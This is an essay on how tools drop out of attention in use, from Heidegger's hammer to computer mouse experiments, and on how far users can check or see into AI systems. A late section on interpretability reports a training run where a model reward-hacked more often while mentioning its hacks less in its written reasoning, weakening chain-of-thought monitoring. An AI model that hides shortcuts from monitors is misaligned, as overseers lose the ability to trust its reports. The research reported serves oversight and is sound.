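# AI that goes unnoticed in use and the user's need to check it

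## How a tool drops out of attention, and why designers want it to

A tool has transparency-in-use when its skilled user acts or perceives through it, attending to the task and not to the tool. A carpenter driving nails thinks about the table she is building and hardly at all about her hammer. The idea comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the standpoint of the person who has it, and chiefly from Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), "transparent" more often means that people can understand a system's inner workings, which is an unrelated property.

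Designers of computer interfaces later adopted transparency-in-use as a goal, but AI assistants have made it harder to say whether the designers were right. An assistant may finish its user's sentences, sort her records or summarise what she has not read, and its output is sometimes wrong. She has an interest in a tool that stays out of her way, but also in noticing, questioning and correcting its errors. Philosophers and researchers in human-computer interaction disagree about how far she can have both.

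### Heidegger's hammer

Heidegger observed that people usually encounter things as equipment for doing something, such as cooking, writing or finding their way, and seldom as bare objects. A person can experience a piece of equipment in three ways, all of which a hammer can illustrate.

A hammer is *ready-to-hand* while it works and the carpenter using it knows her trade. In *The reappearing tool*, Michael Wheeler (2018) writes that the carpenter does not then consciously recognize the hammer, the nails or the bench as independent objects with definite properties, as she would if she stood back and thought about them. She is still aware of the hammering and how it is going, but not of the hammer as a separate item.

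Suppose now that the head works loose, or that the nails prove too soft for the wood. The carpenter still wants to finish the table, but she notices the hammer again, now as a tool that will not do its job. The hammer has become *unready-to-hand*. A disturbance of this kind is usually called a breakdown, and breakdowns vary greatly in severity. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, compares a driver who adjusts almost without effort to a slightly weak clutch with a mechanic who needs explicit knowledge of engines to trace a recurring fault. Roughly, he calls a device more intrusive the more its user has to think about it. A device can intrude without any fault. A badly arranged control panel may work exactly as its makers planned and still force the operator to stop and hunt for a switch.

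If the carpenter puts the hammer down and considers its weight in grams or the colour of its handle, it is *present-at-hand*, an object with measurable properties and no role in what she is doing. Scientists encounter their objects of study in this way. Wheeler points out that a motorist with a puncture, by contrast, sees a damaged tyre rather than a lump of rubber of a certain mass.

Heidegger took the hammer in use as his basic case. He thought that most of a person's dealings with things are of this kind, and that a hammer is first of all something to build with. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this claim against the AI research of the 1960s and 1970s, whose programs represented a thing as a list of facts about it, such as its length, weight, material and use. Dreyfus argued that people who hammer well mostly have no such list in mind, and that a science that starts from such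 lists starts in the wrong place. AI researchers have since changed their methods, partly in reply to him. But his argument could be no stronger than Heidegger's description of tool use. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, remark that the credibility of that description had always depended on whether readers recognised their own experience in it, which not all of them did.

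### The cane, and what practice changes

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty added a case in which the tool is used to perceive. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), he describes a blind person skilled with a cane. She feels the kerb at the cane's far end, rather than feeling the cane and working out where the kerb is. *Bee-ing In the World* (Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand) quotes his remark that getting used to a stick means taking it into "the bulk of our own body". Merleau-Ponty thought the same of a hat or a car. Wheeler compares the cane with the sense organs. Someone whose ears work well hears the street and does not experience her ears as instruments for gathering information. For the skilled cane user, the border between herself and what she perceives is at the tip of the cane rather than at her palm.

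All this holds only for practised users. In *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, Hadeel Naeem compares novices with experts. A master carpenter only has to decide how the pieces of wood should join, while a beginner must also work out how to strike the nail to get that result. Someone new to the cane feels it press against her hand and infers that she must have met the pavement. Naeem extends the comparison to tools for thinking. A person at ease with a calculator intends a sum and takes in the answer, while a person who is not at ease also has to attend to the buttons and the screen. This kind of ease is tied to a particular tool. *Effect of Instrument Structure Alterations on Violin Performance* describes how an instrument recedes from a player's attention after years of playing, and points out that changing its construction alters which action produces which sound,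 and so may disrupt what the player has learned.

Philosophers disagree about how completely an expert stops attending to a tool. The idea that experts act without thinking owes much to Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who in 1986 described skilled action as fast, automatic and effortless, with conscious monitoring left to learners and to abnormal situations. Gloria Andrada, in *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, collects evidence against this view. One case, from the philosopher Barbara Montero, is a classical guitarist who attends to his own movements while he performs and thinks about what to do and when to do it. Andrada also denies that attention must feel like exertion, since people absorbed in a craft or a video game may attend closely without feeling any strain. Her objection counts against the strong claim that skilled users are oblivious of their tools.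 It does not count against the weaker claim that experts, unlike novices, can use a tool without attending to it, which is all that the examples of the hammer and the cane require.

Naeem sets out a proposal by the philosophers Rick Grush and Alison Springle (2019) to explain why practice moves what a cane user perceives from her hand out to the pavement. When the cane strikes the kerb, vibrations travel up the shaft to the hand, receptors in the skin respond, and nerves carry signals to the brain. What she perceives depends on which link in this causal chain her brain assigns the signal to. Grush and Springle call the mapping from neural signals to external causes an internal model. A novice's model maps the signal to the cane shaking in her hand, and she has to infer the pavement from that. With experience, the model comes to map the same signal straight to the pavement. The links it skips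 are transparent, meaning that the user does not perceive them as objects and, if she experiences them at all, experiences them as part of herself. The account also covers action. A practised driver controls the car's speed and heading without thinking about the pressure of her foot or the angle of her arms.

Some physiological evidence supports the general idea. Andrada cites work on macaques in which training with a tool changed how the animals' brains represented the body, though she adds that how fully brains can incorporate tools remains an open question.

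If Grush and Springle are right, transparency comes in degrees, since a model can extend more or less far along the chain. Their account also implies that an expert may miss a tool's quiet failure, because her shortcut is reliable only while the skipped links behave as they did when she learned it. If the tip of her cane wore soft, she would presumably feel soft ground before she suspected the cane. A novice still attends to the cane itself, and so has at least the information needed to suspect it.

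Sensory substitution devices, which deliver through one sense the information that another normally supplies, show the same pattern with more elaborate equipment. In work that the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita began, people blind from birth wore a camera on the head or shoulder, and its images drove an array of vibrators against the back, abdomen or thigh. Those who controlled the camera or their own movements soon learned to judge the number, relative size and position of distant objects, and to reach out and pick things up. Wheeler stresses that they ordinarily experienced the objects and did not feel the buzzing on their skin. Some could deliberately bring the vibrations back into awareness, but they then stopped experiencing the objects.

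The evidence for newer devices is thinner. The North Sense, a small unit attached to the chest with piercings, vibrates when its wearer faces magnetic north. One wearer told the BBC that after several weeks he sometimes didn't feel the vibrations even though the device was working, but he was part of the company that makes it. People also stop feeling a watch strap, but they perceive nothing through it. Transparency-in-use requires that the user gain access to something through the device, as the blind subjects did when they picked up objects.

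### Disturbing a computer mouse

When Dotov and colleagues searched the main database of psychological research in December 2009, they found no article on Heidegger that involved laboratory work. In their own experiments, participants used a computer mouse to steer a pointer and herd a moving dot, trying to keep it near the centre of an on-screen pen. The dot fled from the pointer and also moved somewhat at random, so the task required constant correction, like balancing a pole on a fingertip. Participants also counted backwards aloud by threes. Each trial lasted a minute. About halfway through, for three seconds in one experiment and six in the other, the program made the pointer jump randomly around its correct position, though it still roughly followed the hand. The researchers tuned this fault to make the task hard but not impossible, because Heidegger's unready-to-hand tool is one that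 a person is still trying to use.

In the first experiment, six students wore an infrared marker on the hand that held the mouse, and the researchers analysed its side-to-side acceleration to see how fluctuations in the movement related to one another over time. They used detrended fluctuation analysis, which turns the series into a running total, cuts that total into blocks of *n* samples, fits a straight line within each block and computes F(*n*), the root-mean-square distance of the running total from those lines. Repeating this with different block lengths shows how F(*n*) grows with *n*. Where it grows as a power, F(*n*) ∝ *n*^α, the exponent α describes how the fluctuations correlate over time. A value of 0.5 means white noise, in which the fluctuations are independent. Higher values mean that movements correlate with much earlier ones, and α = 1 is 1/f noise, or pink noise.

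Dotov and colleagues chose this measure because of a theory about what produces long-range correlations. Some researchers distinguish component-dominant systems, in which separate parts with fixed jobs pass results to one another, from interaction-dominant systems, in which the parts continually change one another's activity over many time scales at once. Dotov and colleagues took long-range correlation as a sign of interaction-dominance. They reasoned that if the correlations appear where the hand meets the mouse, then person and mouse are working as one system.

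The exponent was above 0.5 before and after the mouse fault. It dropped during the fault but stayed just above the level of white noise. In the second experiment, the nine participants included in the analysis counted more slowly during the fault and recovered afterwards. Two other students stopped counting when the pointer went wrong and forgot to start again.

Dotov and colleagues interpret the combined results as Heidegger's transition, in which the mouse stops being part of what solves the problem and becomes the problem. They concede that they tracked attention only indirectly. The slower counting shows that something drew attention away from the numbers, but not that the mouse did. Keeping the dot in the pen had also become harder, which would slow the counting even if a participant never thought about the mouse. The researchers themselves describe the two students who abandoned the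 counting as having shifted their attention to the herding. Heidegger's account depends on the difference between attending to a tool and attending to a task that has become difficult, and neither measure distinguishes the two.

Correlated movement does not by itself show that person and mouse form a single system, because component-dominant systems can produce the same noise. Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, acknowledged this problem and reanalysed the movements of the same six people with a stricter measure. A series is multifractal when describing it takes a range of exponents rather than one, a pattern that is harder to produce with separate components. The average spread of exponents fell from 0.236 before the fault to 0.202 during it, as they expected. It stayed low, at 0.199, for the rest of the trial, which they had not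 predicted and attributed to the strain of the disturbance. By this measure, the mouse did not become ready-to-hand again when it began to work properly, although the simpler exponent had recovered.

In *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand* (2017), Dotov, Nie and colleagues ran two new experiments that disturbed the link between hand and pointer more severely. Participants steered worse, but they also recalled more of the features that were irrelevant to the task. The second experiment replicated this finding. Difficulty alone does not readily explain the better recall, since a harder task should leave less attention for irrelevant details. Instead, people who can no longer act through a device seem to start looking at what is in front of them.

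In *Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity*, Pratviel, Deschodt-Arsac and colleagues (2022) had 74 students play a similar herding game with no fault introduced. Thirty-eight used a mouse, and the other 36 wore a glove with reflective markers, which cameras tracked so that the cursor followed the hand. Nearly every recording in both groups showed the multifractal pattern, which the researchers take as evidence that people embody the mouse. However, the spread of exponents was wider with the mouse than with the hand, though nobody supposes that a mouse is more a part of a person than her hand is. The researchers suggest that the larger system of person and mouse contains a richer set of interactions. If so, the spread cannot serve as a simple gauge of how far a tool has receded from attention. This matters in practice because *Multifractal Mice* (Bennett, Roudaut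 and Metatla, 2022) has brought the idea of measuring readiness-to-hand from hand movement to human-computer interaction.

Sanches de Oliveira and colleagues doubt that a person's interaction with their surroundings breaks down when the mouse fails. They argue that the person moves a faulty mouse to find out what is wrong or to fix it, and that these movements show a change in the interaction. In their own experiment, ten students in virtual-reality headsets followed a bee with their gaze, first by sight and sound, then by its buzz alone, then with a buzz that gave no clue to direction. A scaling exponent for their tracking error rose from about 0.33 to 0.52 and then to 0.68, and fell again as the information returned. The students had no hand tool that could break. These figures can't be compared directly with those from the mouse, because they measure error of gaze rather than hand movement,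 but they suggest that such exponents shift when the conditions of a task change, whether or not a tool has failed.

### From description to design goal

Heidegger described how people live with tools and gave no advice to toolmakers, but his description easily leads to advice. Repairing a broken hammer makes it transparent again, so its user stops noticing it. If a tool draws attention when nothing is broken, it therefore seems that someone could improve it until its user stops noticing it too. Wheeler reconstructs the reasoning this way and finds it in the philosopher Alva Noë's remark about doorknobs: "If you even notice the knob, it's potentially bad design".

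Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores introduced software designers to the hammer example and the notion of breakdown in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), and urged them to anticipate where breakdowns would occur. Donald Norman, a cognitive psychologist and design writer, complained in a 1990 essay that interfaces get in the way. He wanted to spend his energy on the job, not on the interface. In *The Invisible Computer* (1998), he called for tools that fit the task so well that they feel like a natural extension of the person.

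Mark Weiser, of the Xerox PARC laboratory, applied the goal to whole surroundings. His essay "The Computer for the 21st Century" (1991) opens with the claim that the most profound technologies are those that disappear. His model was writing, since people take in a street sign without noticing that they are reading, and he named Heidegger's ready-to-hand among the precedents for the idea. He and John Seely Brown later called for calm technology, which keeps people informed from the edge of their attention. One of their examples was a plastic cord that hung from a small motor in an office ceiling and whirled when the computer network was busy but barely moved when it was quiet. Calm technology differs from invisible technology because it is meant to pass easily from the edge of attention to its centre and back. A person in that office could look up at the cord whenever she had reason to.

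Steve Krug made the goal a rule in the title of his 2000 web design handbook, *Don't Make Me Think*. Krug argued that a page should be self-evident, so that visitors don't have to work out where they are or what they can click. In 2013, according to Wheeler, the designer Thomas Wendt observed that people in his field tend to associate invisible interfaces with efficiency and visible ones with clumsiness.

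Designers have a good main reason for wanting tools to go unnoticed. Attention is limited, and people who have to spread it over more tasks do worse at some of them. Psychologists had established this long before the experiment with the disturbed mouse. The students whose counting faltered in that experiment are a small further example, as are the users of the camera and vibrators who stopped perceiving the objects when they attended to the buzzing on their skin. A writer who has to hunt for a menu stops thinking about her paragraph and may have lost her train of thought by the time she returns to it. Self-evident interfaces can also be used by people who lack the explicit knowledge that other interfaces require.

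The strength of this reason depends on what the user would gain by attending to the tool. Andrada's guitarist gains something by thinking about his fingers. Attending to a doorknob gains the user nothing, because anyone can see at once whether the door has opened. It is harder to tell whether a program has sorted or summarised documents correctly, since the result can look right and be wrong.

Norman's phrase about an extension of the person has a literal counterpart in philosophy. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can be part of a person's cognitive processes and not only aids to them. Their example is Otto, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address there as someone else would recall it, and on their view the notebook is part of his memory.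 Supporters of the thesis disagree about whether the notebook must also go unnoticed. Supporters of the rival view, embedded cognition, agree that thought depends heavily on notebooks and phones, but they regard these as outside support for a mind that is inside the body. Wheeler illustrates the difference with a lost phone. If the phone was part of its owner's memory, losing it is equivalent to losing some of her neurons. If it only supported her memory, the loss may distress her but leaves her mental machinery intact. Dotov and colleagues offer their mouse experiment as evidence for the extended mind, but a defender of embedded cognition can accept all their measurements and say that they describe a mind inside the body in close causal contact with a tool.

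## Seeing through a system and seeing into it

Phenomenologists call a computer mouse transparent once its user stops noticing it. Public bodies that call for transparent AI want people to be able to see how it works. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI made transparency one of its seven key requirements for the technology, and wanted people to be able to trace a system's decisions and get an explanation of them. Computer scientists add to the confusion by often calling a process transparent when its users can't see it at all. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart point out that the debates about tools and about accountable AI have largely proceeded separately. The two kinds of transparency also seem to conflict, because users would have to pay attention to the workings of a system that they are meant not to notice.

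### What the two terms cover

A system has reflective transparency to the degree that a person can see into it and learn how it works, what its makers built it from and what it does to its users. Andrada and colleagues treat both reflective transparency and transparency-in-use as matters of degree that depend on the particular person as well as the system. An accountant may fluently use a program that baffles her trainee, while neither of them could read the code that its programmer finds clear.

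The philosopher Richard Heersmink had already distinguished two ways in which a device that conveys information can be easy to use, and Andrada and colleagues count both as transparency-in-use. Procedural transparency is how fluently a person can operate the device. Representational transparency, which Heersmink later renamed informational transparency, is how easily she can interpret what the device displays. A novice sailor may easily call up a weather chart on her phone but not know what the isobars mean, while a retired meteorologist may read the chart at a glance but struggle with the phone. Neither kind of transparency depends on the information being accurate. Anyone who reads English immediately understands the sentence "the museum opens at nine", even if it is false.

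Andrada and colleagues divide reflective transparency into three kinds. The most discussed, information transparency, is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its algorithms and training data, so that people can judge whether it is fair, safe or lawful. It is unrelated to Heersmink's informational transparency, despite the similar name. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues divide information transparency further. Data transparency is knowing and having access to a system's training data, and algorithmic transparency is being able to explain why the system produced a particular output. They examined ChatGPT and Google's Bard in 2023 and found both systems lacking in both kinds of transparency. Users could learn from videos and popular articles how such models work in general, but not why a model had given a particular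 answer to their question.

How much a developer should disclose depends on who needs to know. Naik, Passi and colleagues interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026). All of them had built systems in which several language models work together. Some wanted developers to see the inner workings so that they could find bugs. Others thought mainly of users, and wanted them to know the system's limits. One remarked that companies list everything a product can do but very rarely what it can't. A list of what a product can't do would help users decide which answers to check, although it wouldn't explain how the system works.

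Material transparency concerns the physical side of a system, including its hardware, energy use, and the labour and mining behind it. Andrada and colleagues cite an estimate that training some AI systems emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes, which few users of those systems would know. Transformational transparency concerns how a technology changes its users. Someone who relies on satellite navigation for years may become worse at finding her way and not realise it until the device fails.

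These kinds of disclosure matter in different ways to a person who wants to check an answer. Knowing the age of the map data helps her judge whether a route is good, but knowing how much energy the calculation used does not. How long-term use of the device has affected her sense of direction also matters, because it influences whether she would recognise a bad route.

### Having one without the other

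Neuropsychologists use the term "double dissociation" when brain damage can destroy either of two abilities and spare the other, which is evidence that the abilities are separate. Wheeler applies the term to the two kinds of transparency. People may understand exactly how a device works while it is broken and takes all their attention, and they may use a device without noticing it even though they cannot understand how it works. Users therefore can't infer from one kind of transparency whether a system has the other.

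A system can have transparency-in-use, reflective transparency, both, or neither. Facebook's feed ranking, which Andrada and colleagues discuss under its early name EdgeRank, had a great deal of the first and very little of the second. It selected the posts that appeared in a person's feed. People scrolling through the feed focused on their friends' news and hardly noticed the ranking. They could not see how the ranking chose posts and had few ways to change it.

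Andrada and colleagues suggest that some industrial decision-support systems are the reverse. A program might advise the operator of a chemical plant and list every rule and sensor reading behind its advice. She could trace any recommendation to its source, but only by working through many screens, and she would never stop noticing the program. A system may also lack both properties. A clerk in a benefits office might struggle with a badly designed form and then receive a refusal that neither she nor the applicant can explain. Such a system can still be useful, but it will be hard to control when it goes wrong.

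Satellite navigation can offer both, at different times. A good device lets a driver on an unfamiliar road follow its directions while keeping her eyes on the traffic. The evening before, she may want to know why it avoids the coast road, or to change how it weighs tolls against travel time. The same software can let her do this while she isn't driving, when the extra information endangers nobody.

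Andrada and colleagues doubt that a technology can have both properties to a high degree at once. A hammer seems to be a counterexample. A carpenter can see exactly how a hammer drives a nail, yet she stops noticing it when she works. She could examine it at any moment, and being able to do so doesn't distract her. But she can't easily examine the hammer and hammer well at the same time. The conflict is over her attention at a given moment, and it gets worse with more complex technologies, because a glance is enough to understand a hammer, while an explanation of a route might fill a screen.

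### Acting, and reconsidering how one acts

Andrada and colleagues use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between basic and strong agency to work out when each property matters. Basic agency is the capacity to act. Strong agency is the capacity to reflect on what one does, evaluate it, and organise one's projects over time. With technology, basic agency means getting something done with a device, and strong agency means being able to reconsider and change how one uses it. Their table relates the two properties to these two capacities roughly as follows.

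| | Basic agency | Strong agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency-in-use** | Fluent action through a device requires it | It can help people regulate a technology, but can also interfere with reflection on it |
| **Reflective transparency** | Too much of it, the wrong sort, or the wrong moment can hinder action | Deliberating about a technology and reshaping one's use of it require it |

Two of these entries are straightforward. Fluent action requires a tool that leaves attention free for the task, and a person who can't find out how a feed chooses its posts has no basis for objecting to the choice. The claim that transparency-in-use can help people regulate a technology needs more explanation than Andrada and colleagues give it. One plausible reason is that people also exercise control through interfaces. A driver who finds her navigation app's settings page hard to use will probably leave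 the route preferences unchanged.

The claim that reflective transparency can hinder action rests on the example of the driver. Andrada and colleagues write that a navigation system that obtrusively alerted her to route changes or road conditions would probably be very dangerous. An intrusive alert might well be dangerous, but a warning of ice ahead tells her about the road, which she should be attending to, and not about the navigation system. A better example would be a display of the route calculation that appeared while she was overtaking.

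They add that Bratman's distinction may be incorrect, and that the two forms of agency may be more entangled than their table suggests. Their conclusion does not depend on a sharp boundary. They recommend that AI systems people use constantly should have some of both properties, and accept that some reflective opacity is harmless.

### Two other senses of opaque and transparent

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" to describe computer simulations, which carry out far more steps than anyone could follow. By his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. An element is epistemically relevant if it bears on whether the result is justified, as a rounding rule might but the colour of the computer's case does not.

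Humphreys defined epistemic opacity relative to a person and a time. A programmer who wrote a climate model may know every relevant step this year and have forgotten half of them in ten years, while her colleague may never have known them. Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential epistemic opacity, in which an agent could not know all the relevant elements of a process, given the kind of being it is. A simulation with billions of steps is essentially opaque to every human, even if its source code is public and short.

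Epistemic opacity is close to a lack of reflective transparency but differs from it in two ways. Reflective transparency covers matters such as cobalt mining and the decline of a user's sense of direction, which don't affect whether a particular result is right. It also comes in degrees, while a single unknown relevant step is enough to make a process epistemically opaque. By that standard, a pocket calculator is opaque to nearly all its users. They still have good reason to trust it, because calculators have an excellent record and anyone can test one by working a few sums by hand.

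In *Being No One* (2003), the German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger calls a conscious representation "transparent" when the person who has it can attend only to what it represents, and not to the earlier processing that produced it. Someone looking at an apple experiences the apple but not her brain constructing a representation of it, so she seems to herself to be in direct contact with the apple. A lucid dreamer is a partial exception, because she knows she is dreaming and recognises what she sees as the work of her own mind.

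The transparency Metzinger describes clearly resembles that of the hammer and the cane, but it differs in two ways. A tool's user can usually undo the transparency, as when the cane user decides to feel the cane in her palm, but the person with the apple cannot observe the processing in her visual cortex, however closely she attends. Tools also become transparent through practice, which most of what Metzinger describes does not require.

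### Interface, mechanism and output

A person working with an AI system can attend to three things. The interface is the set of keys, menus, text boxes or voice commands she operates. The mechanism is the process that turns her request into a result. The output is that result, such as a route, a summary or a sorted list. Designers who say that software should disappear usually mean the interface. Calls for explainable AI are mostly about the mechanism.

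To check an answer, a user has to attend to the output and compare it with something else, but she does not have to attend to the interface or know the mechanism. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Anyone can confirm the product by multiplying, and confirm that both factors are prime by trying a few small divisors, without knowing how the program found them. The process may be epistemically opaque to the user, and essentially so, while she can see the result and easily test it.

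Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT for an essay on the extended mind with references, and it cited a 2018 article by B. Hutchinson in the journal *Philosophical Psychology* that does not exist. They note that an expert would more or less see this at once, while a novice might think the reference is real. But the novice could search the journal's contents for 2018, which takes a minute and requires no knowledge of the extended mind or of language models. Her main difficulty is that nothing about the reference gives her a reason to search.

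An interface that goes unnoticed therefore need not make an answer harder to check. An editor who no longer notices her word processor can still read the text in it with great suspicion, and she reads better because she doesn't have to think about the menus. If a fluent tool does reduce scrutiny, it must be because the user also stops examining the output. For example, a driver who hears "turn left" may act on the instruction without considering that it could be wrong about the best route, just as she uses the interface without thinking about it.

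Knowing the mechanism is still useful because it can help a user predict where errors are likely and check those answers. A driver who knows that her maps are five years old will be careful near new housing estates. The mechanism matters more when nobody can test the output directly. If a program predicts which of two patients is more likely to fall ill within ten years, a doctor who has to choose a treatment today can't wait to see whether it was right. She can ask how well its past predictions turned out. She can also ask whether it relied on something irrelevant, such as the hospital where a scan was made, but answering that requires some view of the mechanism.

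### How far anyone can see into current models

Even the companies that build the most capable AI models can't see into them well. A large language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Its developers can read every number but mostly can't say what the numbers do. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and for years the most ambitious of them hoped to break whole models down into components that people could understand.

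Two leading groups have moved away from that aim. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its team had mainly tried to understand the mechanisms of neural networks in full, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tools that inspect a model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

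A language model processes text through a series of layers. One recent instrument available to these researchers, the Jacobian lens, translates the activity in a middle layer into words for the concepts that the model seems to be representing there. It does this by averaging, over many positions in many texts, how small changes in that layer would affect later processing. Some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activity into clusters, largely discards the clusters that give poor readings, and then filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. The lens still produces only a list of concepts, which is much less than an account of how the model arrived at its answer. The need for filtering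 also shows that researchers have to check the lens's output, just as users have to check the model's.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The model generates this text in the same way as its answers, and the text may leave out what determined the result, though it looks like a direct view of the mechanism and anyone who can read can follow it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model.

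Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which training widened the gap between what a model did and what its written reasoning disclosed. Developers train models by rewarding good solutions, but a model sometimes earns the reward through an unintended shortcut, which is known as reward hacking. Google examined a small training run, separate from any model it released, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

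Someone who had monitored this model only by reading its reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer, when its solutions showed they were becoming more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. The two runs show that written reasoning can become less informative while still reading like an explanation, but they are too small to show how large the effect would be in a commercial model.

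Overseers therefore rely on whatever evidence is available. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. This is a more modest goal than understanding the mechanism, and the institute warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Ordinary users also can't use most of these techniques. Someone who asks a commercial assistant to summarise a contract can't see the assistant's internal activity and has only the summary, the contract and perhaps some written reasoning of uncertain value.

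### Whether a visible mechanism teaches the user

A user who has to judge answers by their content needs to know something about the subject, and her tools affect how much she knows. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), the complexity scientist David Krakauer proposes a mathematical model of this effect. He calls a tool complementary if its user keeps the skill after losing the tool, and competitive if using it more makes her more dependent on it. His standard examples are the map, which leaves its reader with knowledge of the area, and satellite navigation, which tends not to.

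The model follows two quantities between 0 and 1. Competence, *c*, is how well a person would do the task without the tool. Reliance, *x*, is the share of steps that she hands over to it. With his symbols slightly simplified, they change over time as follows:

d*c*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *x*)(τ − *c*) − μ*xc*

d*x*/d*t* = β*a*σ(*c*₀ − *c*)(1 − *x*) − [α(1 − *a*) + ε]*x*

In the first equation, the user learns from the steps she performs herself, at a rate *r*, and loses skill through the steps she hands over, at a rate μ. Learning stops at a ceiling, τ, which Krakauer calls the tool's transparency and which is the fraction of the tool's working that a user can rebuild in her own mind. In the second equation, *a* is how readily available the tool is. The function σ rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 as her competence falls below a threshold *c*₀, so people whose skill has slipped are much more tempted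 to hand over the work. The remaining constants set how quickly people take up the tool and give it up again.

Because low skill encourages reliance and reliance lowers skill, two people with the same tool can end up with very different levels of skill. When τ is near 1 and availability is 0.6, competence can settle at 0.99 or at 0.19. The equilibrium between them, at 0.67, is unstable, so people move away from it. If availability rises above about 0.87, the skilled state disappears and everyone becomes dependent. Skill then returns only if availability falls below about 0.38. Krakauer uses this to explain why an adult who learned arithmetic before she owned a calculator can keep the skill, while a child who has a calculator from the start may never acquire it.

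Prior skill protects a person only if she can rebuild much of the tool's working. If τ is low enough, the skilled state does not exist at any level of prior learning, and even an expert navigator eventually loses her skill if she uses a device whose calculations are hidden. According to Krakauer, a user who reconstructs and verifies a language model's output does the work herself and learns a method from it, while a user who accepts answers uncritically learns nothing she could use without the model. He adds that a user can't internalize a big enough model, however visible its workings are. His notion of transparency is therefore narrower than reflective transparency, since nobody could run a language model in her head even if every number in it were published.

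Some evidence fits Krakauer's account. In a three-year study, habitual users of satellite navigation lost spatial memory in proportion to their use, and the heavier users had not started with a worse sense of direction. Other researchers found that travellers who followed a guide learned less about a route than those who read a map. But Krakauer estimated where maps, abacuses and navigation devices lie on his scale of transparency because he lacked data. He also acknowledges that no study has measured competence and reliance together in one system, and that the evidence for two stable states is indirect.

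The first equation also has the odd implication that practice can reduce skill. If a person's competence is above τ, the learning term becomes negative, so a skilled navigator who owns an opaque device but performs every step herself still loses skill until she falls to the device's ceiling. Krakauer restricts the model to people who always work with tools, which excludes someone who doesn't use the device, but this restriction doesn't explain why practice should make anyone worse.

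The comparison of maps with satellite navigation also mixes two differences. A map shows the layout of an area but leaves its reader to plan the route, whereas a navigation device plans it for her. Krakauer argues that frequency of use alone can't explain the gap, because map readers and device users differ in what they remember after comparable exposure to the same routes. But the map readers may have learned more simply because they did more of the work. A device that displayed its route calculation but still announced every turn would help separate the two explanations. If its users remembered no more than users of ordinary devices, the map's advantage would seem to come from the work its reader does.

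## Whether a tool must go unnoticed to be part of the mind

Supporters of the extended mind thesis need a way to tell which things are part of a person's mind and which are merely around her. Someone who falls down the stairs interacts with the staircase, but, as Facchin remarks in *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing* (2022), hardly anyone would call the staircase part of her mind. Several philosophers have proposed that a tool can be part of its user's mind only if she uses it transparently, that is, without noticing it. If they are right, an AI assistant that a person keeps noticing is not part of her mind, however much it helps her.

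### The transparency condition

Evan Thompson and Mog Stapleton held in 2009 that something outside the body counts as part of the cognitive system only if it functions transparently in the body's dealings with its surroundings. Wheeler also considers transparency necessary, but not sufficient. Clark's position is less clear. Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, quote him saying in 2008 that experience is "no more than a clue" to whether a mind extends. In 2015, however, he relied on fluid, unreflective use to distinguish tools that have become part of a mind from tools that someone merely uses with care.

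The condition is based on where people feel the boundary is between themselves and the world. Naeem illustrates this with the camera that drives vibrators on the skin. A new user feels a buzz and infers that there is a chair ahead. She is ascribing a property to the device, so the device is one of the things in the world that she perceives. Once she perceives the chair without having to infer it, the device is on her side of the boundary, as part of what she perceives with. Supporters of the condition take cognition to be what happens on the subject's side, and conclude that only a transparently used tool can be part of it.

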